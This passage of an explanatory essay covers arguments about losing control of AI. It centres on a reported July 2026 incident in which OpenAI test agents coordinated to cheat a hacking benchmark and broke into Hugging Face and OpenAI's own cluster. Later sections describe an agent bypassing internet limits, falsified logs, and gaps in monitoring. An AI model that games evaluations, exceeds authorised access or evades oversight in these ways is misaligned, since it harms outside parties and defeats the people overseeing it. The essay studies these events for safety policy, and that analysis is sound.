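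Ellen replies that a mechanism for correcting stored bits can't detect errors in how a whole system behaves. The fingerprint can confirm that a program hasn't changed since yesterday, but not that it will behave well in an unforeseen situation. Machinery that learns also changes its own code by design. This is a good reply for the machinery he defines, but it depends on that definition. An owner could freeze the software, test every update, and regularly restore the machines from a sealed archive. These precautions would slow the machinery's adaptation, but that would be dangerous only if a rival adapted faster.

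The same critic argues that a single AI system with no rivals would not have this problem. If it wanted people to survive, it would notice the danger and act differently. Conditions on Earth would then depend on its decisions rather than on selection. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* treats even a single system as a population of parts, as a body is a population of cells, so selection could still act among the parts.

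Bodies are mixed evidence for this. Cancer causes about one in six human deaths, so selection among parts can defeat a well-coordinated whole. But Ellen also claims that a system gets worse at tracking its own side effects as it grows, and bodies don't follow that rule. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people but die of cancer less often, partly because they have many extra copies of a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves. Elephant cells don't redesign themselves as learning machines would, so elephants show only that size alone doesn't have to weaken control.

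### Does control require prediction?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that control must fall short. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports this claim with the example of three bodies orbiting one another. Small errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially, so nobody can predict their paths for long. If the world behaves like this, the summary suggests, an AI system can't foresee the effects of its own actions well enough to control them.

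Control can work without long-range prediction, though. The James Webb Space Telescope is itself in a three-body problem with the Sun and the Earth. It circles a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where an object can keep pace with the planet, but the point is unstable, and without correction the telescope would drift away faster and faster. Engineers keep it in place by measuring the drift and firing small thrusters every few weeks, which doesn't require predicting where it would otherwise be in a century.

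This works because the engineers can detect the drift in time and can push the telescope back. To prove their claim, Landry and Ellen would have to show that self-sufficient machinery must eventually drift in a harmful way that no measurement reveals in time or no action can reverse. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not include this proof. When a reader asked for it, Ellen replied that conveying the argument takes long conversations. *The Control Problem* includes no formal reasoning either.

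Ellen compares the search for a safe version of such machinery to the search for a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, which they have tested in many experiments. The nearest equivalent in the study of control is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published in 1956. It states that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. The law sets a real limit, but only disturbances that would push the outcome outside acceptable bounds matter. Nobody has counted these for a planet full of machines or shown that they must outnumber the available responses.

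### People as the selectors

Hendrycks thinks nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection, even though for now people decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. A company that picks the safer but slower agent may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers end up choosing whatever competition rewards.

Hendrycks's own example of air travel suggests that he overestimates the power of competition. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Airlines and aircraft makers competed throughout, but a regulator had to approve each new design and each change to an existing one, so competition favoured cheap aircraft only among those that passed. Hendrycks uses the example to argue for similar regulation of AI, but says AI rules should come before accidents, whereas most aviation rules came after them.

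Hendrycks also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that band together against any system that tries to dominate. It could work if no single system was stronger than the rest combined and the members didn't collude against people. He suggests keeping them dependent on people, perhaps by designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. But he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce systems that get around this.

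If it did, people would no longer be doing the selecting, and the machinery would be close to the kind Landry describes. Regulators can stop an unsafe aircraft design because its maker needs their permission. Self-sufficient machinery would need nobody's permission, so the aviation example is weak evidence that people could stop it once it was built. It is better evidence that they could prevent it from being built.

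### Sacred cattle

Self-sufficient machines might also restrain themselves. A critic in the debate over *The Control Problem* gave the example of cows in India, which people could eat but the Hindu majority has never accepted eating. A more intelligent species can evidently hold back from exploiting a weaker one for a very long time. A machine civilisation might have a similar taboo against damaging the living world.

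Ellen gave several answers. Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short on an evolutionary timescale. People gain by keeping cows alive because cows give milk. Some people in India also slaughter or export cows. Cows and people need almost the same air, water and temperature, so whatever keeps people alive tends to keep cows alive. Machines would have no such overlap with us. Finally, restraint would have to be practically universal, because any machines that abandoned it could keep growing until they had displaced everyone else.

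The point about time is weak, because Landry estimates that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. A taboo that lasted 4,000 years would have held more than eight times that long, although machines would go through far more generations in the same time. The point about shared needs is much stronger, because people have never had to protect cows from conditions that people needed.

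Ellen is right that universal restraint fails if nobody enforces it, since a group that ignores it eventually reaches half, whether it starts with 1% or 0.01%. But most Indian states ban the slaughter of cows, and India has about 190 million cattle. Enforcement has worked there despite many violations, perhaps because people give up fairly little by obeying. India is still one of the world's largest exporters of beef, nearly all of it buffalo meat.

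### Heat, chemicals and room to grow

Ellen argues that machines and living things need different conditions, starting from how hardware is made. People must stay near room temperature throughout their lives, whereas making chips takes extreme heat and poisonous chemicals. Dry air with little oxygen would also suit machines, since it would slow rust. Yet chip plants keep the heat and chemicals inside sealed equipment while people work a few metres away at about 20 °C, and computers run in ordinary offices. The needs do differ, but the conditions machines need can exist without changing the whole planet.

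The conflict becomes unavoidable if the machinery keeps growing. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If the machinery's energy use started at humanity's present level, came from nuclear power and grew by 5% a year, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in about 130 years. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about 6 °C to radiate a tenth more, even before effects such as melting ice added to the warming.

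That would happen whatever the machines were made of, and it would happen to a human economy that grew in the same way. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that people have a reason to stop growing their economy because they depend on the environment, while machines would not. Machines with the goal of human survival would also have a reason to stop, so the argument again depends on whether selection would remove that goal.

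Machines could also grow in the rest of the solar system, which has plenty of energy and minerals. Ellen thinks that expecting them to go would be like expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Some would stay because leaving is harder, and those would multiply. This is a reasonable objection to relying on machines to leave voluntarily, but it doesn't rule out machines in space preventing others from growing on Earth.

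### How long is "eventually"?

One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the argument holds only over infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Another doubted that small errors must build up into a failure, since people already run some systems with very low failure rates. The summary's author replied that the arguments don't assume infinite time. Landry's estimate of under 500 years rests on qualitative reasons, such as machines' ability to reuse existing software and build new parts in days or months. Deriving a date from those reasons would require figures for the size of the advantage and the speed of correction.

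Even infinite time would not by itself make displacement certain. If the chance of losing control for good were 1% every century, the total chance would reach 63% over 10,000 years and keep approaching certainty. But if the controllers learned from near misses and halved the risk each century, the total would never exceed 2%, however long the machinery ran. Displacement is therefore certain only if the risk does not fall quickly towards zero. Landry and Ellen believe it wouldn't, because they think control gets harder as machinery grows, but they have not proved that it does.

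The early steps of the argument are well supported. Prediction has limits, learning machinery changes, and selection follows when some variants spread faster than others. Landry and Ellen assume that correction must always fall behind, and that growth would continue until it left no room for life. If either assumption is wrong, extinction would be possible but not certain. Small doubts about each step also add up. The summary has eight steps before its conclusion, and if each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all eight hold would be only 43%.

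A 43% chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason not to build the machinery. When the critic who brought up the sacred cattle said that Ellen's arguments showed, at best, that the problem was unsolvable in practice, Ellen replied that this would be enough to justify doing everything possible to restrict companies' development of AI.

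## Losing control suddenly: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The process Landry describes would take centuries, but people could also lose control of AI systems within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which hints at how this might start.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. By this definition, a driver who skids on ice and then straightens the car has not lost control. Other fields also use the phrase for less serious events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found that the car industry uses it for the skid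 itself.

The report concentrates on cases where AI systems actively undermine oversight. It treats passive loss of control as a separate problem, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss as two different catastrophic risks.

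Gradual disempowerment is passive and calls for different remedies than a sudden loss of control, where there are particular systems to switch off and every hour matters. People may lose influence over decades without any system misbehaving, and switching one off might stop a hospital's bookings and restore nobody's influence.

People can lose control of an AI system suddenly only if it is able to undermine their control, it tends to use that ability, and they have put it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has little chance to copy itself to other computers, whatever its tendencies, but an agent with access to a cloud computing account has more.

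Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk. Agents lost track of long tasks, and when models tried to evade oversight in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

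Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but they think society is very likely to face a threat of losing control of AI eventually. They expect companies to keep giving more capable systems more access, because it is profitable, until some systems could cause a loss of control if anything went wrong. An ordinary malfunction might then be enough, even if engineers had solved the alignment problem. This argument, like Landry's, depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk. Stix and colleagues recommend trying to do so indefinitely, with emergency plans, monitoring and tight limits on what each system may do.

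### Five days in July

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but it left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

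Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as an improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

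Impossible tasks caused most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that worked longest tried increasingly risky methods.

They soon had a way to produce the flags by cheating. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got each flag and reject any obtained dishonestly, so they organised joint projects to deceive it. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents whose runs were nearly over for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

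The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 11 July hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to break into its systems, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and login details for its messaging platform.

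Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that they were mainly after clues about how the scorer worked. The agents had also misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A few left, and one noted that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated that as permission. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea because it meant manipulating a real person.

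In a human organisation, an employee who refuses to take part can also warn somebody. OpenAI describes agents that declined, and some that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, but none that alerted its staff.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
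| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using messages and the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in the ExploitGym test start a new board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
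| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and that it found no sign the attackers had tampered with the models it offers to the public. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

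Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack at its peak. Activity had fallen by 13 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The team that saw the messages in May had information that the managers handling the July outage lacked. OpenAI also had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be generous, since the company improved its monitoring knowing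 what had happened.

Wijk and colleagues needed AI to find out what had happened. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, read the material. It made errors that they were slow to catch. They did not notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

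OpenAI could also redact their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls this the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that the AI did something that would have been a serious felony for a person. Whether it was a loss of control in the technical sense depends on the definition:

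| Definition | What counts | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Partly: OpenAI failed to direct the agents but could shut them down |
| Bill by US senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Among other things, AI operates beyond the scope its operators intended | Yes |
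| Strict loss of control, in Stix and colleagues | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | No |

Stix and colleagues also have a category called deviation, for events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The July intrusion fits best there. Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions lead people to raise false alarms, but if the definition covers only the most severe events, people may miss the warning in smaller ones.

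The incident does establish that agents can act together on a large scale without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI had given each agent its own task, but hundreds of them ended up with a shared project, a division of labour and something like a chain of command. They kept up this joint work for days, which weakens the reassurance in the February report. The incident is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack its surroundings could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers get. A hundredfold drop might have left seven attackers instead of 700, though one agent was enough to start the message board.

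The agents did not escape from human power in any lasting way. The model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, with electricity that people supplied, and when the staff understood what was happening they began to shut it down. The three ways in which people can be necessary did not all hold here. Nobody took part in the attack, but the agents depended on people for everything they ran on. People also had control over the agents, but failed to use it for eleven days because they did not know that they needed to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

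Cotra's personal view, published in Planned Obsolescence, is that this was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. An agent with the same habits that was better at hiding them might not have set off the 19 July alert.

### Pressing the switch

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for new models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyberattack ability.

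September's pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

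Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a model that is nearly ready to sell is better evidence of control than a two-week pause between training runs, because it costs far more.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

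So people could still stop these systems, and sometimes did, but each company decided for itself when to stop them and when it was safe to restart them.

### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this problem on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Unlike coordination, admitting evaluators doesn't require other companies to take part. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

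If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind a rival that carries on, and can probably catch up. If it stops for four months, the rival's systems can handle tasks twice as long. In February Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

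Investors add to the pressure. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That valuation depends largely on products OpenAI has not yet released.

Platformer describes a debate that followed the METR and Redwood report, over whether lawmakers should hurry to build ways of pacing AI development. The American government has shown little interest in doing so. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

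In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A month later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. This shows how much speed the company would have to give up to follow the advice in Amodei's essay, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored that advice, because much of the acceleration came before the essay.

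### Rules that require a person

Governments and companies have also tried to write human control into rules of varying force. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might have noticed in June that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its cybersecurity tests, but under the accord nobody could have ordered the company to extend that monitoring.

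The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run a power grid, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or an equivalent.

These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. A law that came into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Keeping the original date would have made little difference to an incident like July's, because the act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the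 market.

The EU's code of practice for the most general models partly covers this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's list of warning signs, which includes deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Stix and colleagues note that California, too, requires developers to identify and report loss-of-control incidents. But the Californian law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the July attack, which hurt nobody, would not count.

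Nuclear weapons are the case where most people would insist on a human decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them, the first time the leaders of the United States and China had said so together. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. A president could also keep the decision while software determined which warnings the president saw and how much time was left to think.

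In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right, and the alarm turned out to have been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's check was useful because he had knowledge of nuclear war that the system lacked and was willing to disbelieve its warning.

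### Why people approve

Many people who oversee automated systems do worse than Petrov did. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In aviation and similar work, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them mistaken. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Article 14 requires companies to make overseers aware of automation bias. This may help with overseers' favourable views of AI, but it doesn't reduce the effort of correcting mistakes.

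An overseer who approves too readily may not be lazy. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions and one of them is harmful. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. Someone who spends a minute on each action will work for about two days and may still miss the harmful one, since Bainbridge's operators could not keep watching a quiet process for much more than half an hour. Checking also seems more wasteful with each day that nothing goes wrong.

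Relying on the system can also weaken the skills an overseer needs. In a clinical study cited in the same report, clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. A chatbot that helped people write shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. This is a more awkward problem, because the person checking the text no longer has an independent view to check it against. Researchers have had some success with making people think slowly and deliberately before they accept a suggestion, but this takes up time that the company bought the system to save.

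One remedy is to make pausing the default. Since July OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, staff who are tired or unsure stop the machine, when previously they would have let it continue. The rule works only for dangers that set off an alert, and only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't learn to dismiss them.

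OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. This would take people out of the shutdown decision in order to keep them in control. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face within hours of targeting it in earnest, and a human committee might not have met by then. But people would still have to choose what triggers the shutdown and be able to test it, and they would have reason to test it often if any agent could tamper with its own records.

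### Ruling people it still needs

If an AI system did get past these checks, it would still need people, because no machines can yet keep the chips, power stations and mines going by themselves. Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI marks the point at which they can. But needing people would not necessarily stop AI from holding power before then.

Around 1900, roughly 1,000 officials of the Indian Civil Service administered British rule over nearly 300 million people. They relied on Indian soldiers, clerks, railwaymen and taxpayers for almost everything. Indians could have brought the government down by refusing to work for it, and from 1920 Gandhi led mass non-cooperation campaigns to do that, but India did not become independent until 1947. Anyone who refused alone risked losing their job or going to prison, and deprived the government of only one worker.

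An AI system in power could rely on the same difficulty, and it might not need force. It could pay wages through ordinary companies to people who didn't know whom they were working for. Cotra suggests that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building, perhaps in secret, the infrastructure that would make the systems self-sufficient. The agents that argued over whether to email a dataset's owner had already considered enlisting a person but decided against it.

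A system in this position could not outlive the people it ruled, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive but much less reason to keep them free. Their protection would last only until the robots and power stations could run without human help.

People might not know when AI had become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, a few humans still have jobs, and nobody can be sure whether those humans are irreplaceable. She argues for putting controls in place before self-sufficient AI has obviously arrived, since AI systems might take power while they still needed people for physical work. A system that tried to take power this year would also be trying to become more self-sufficient, and she thinks people could watch for signs of that.
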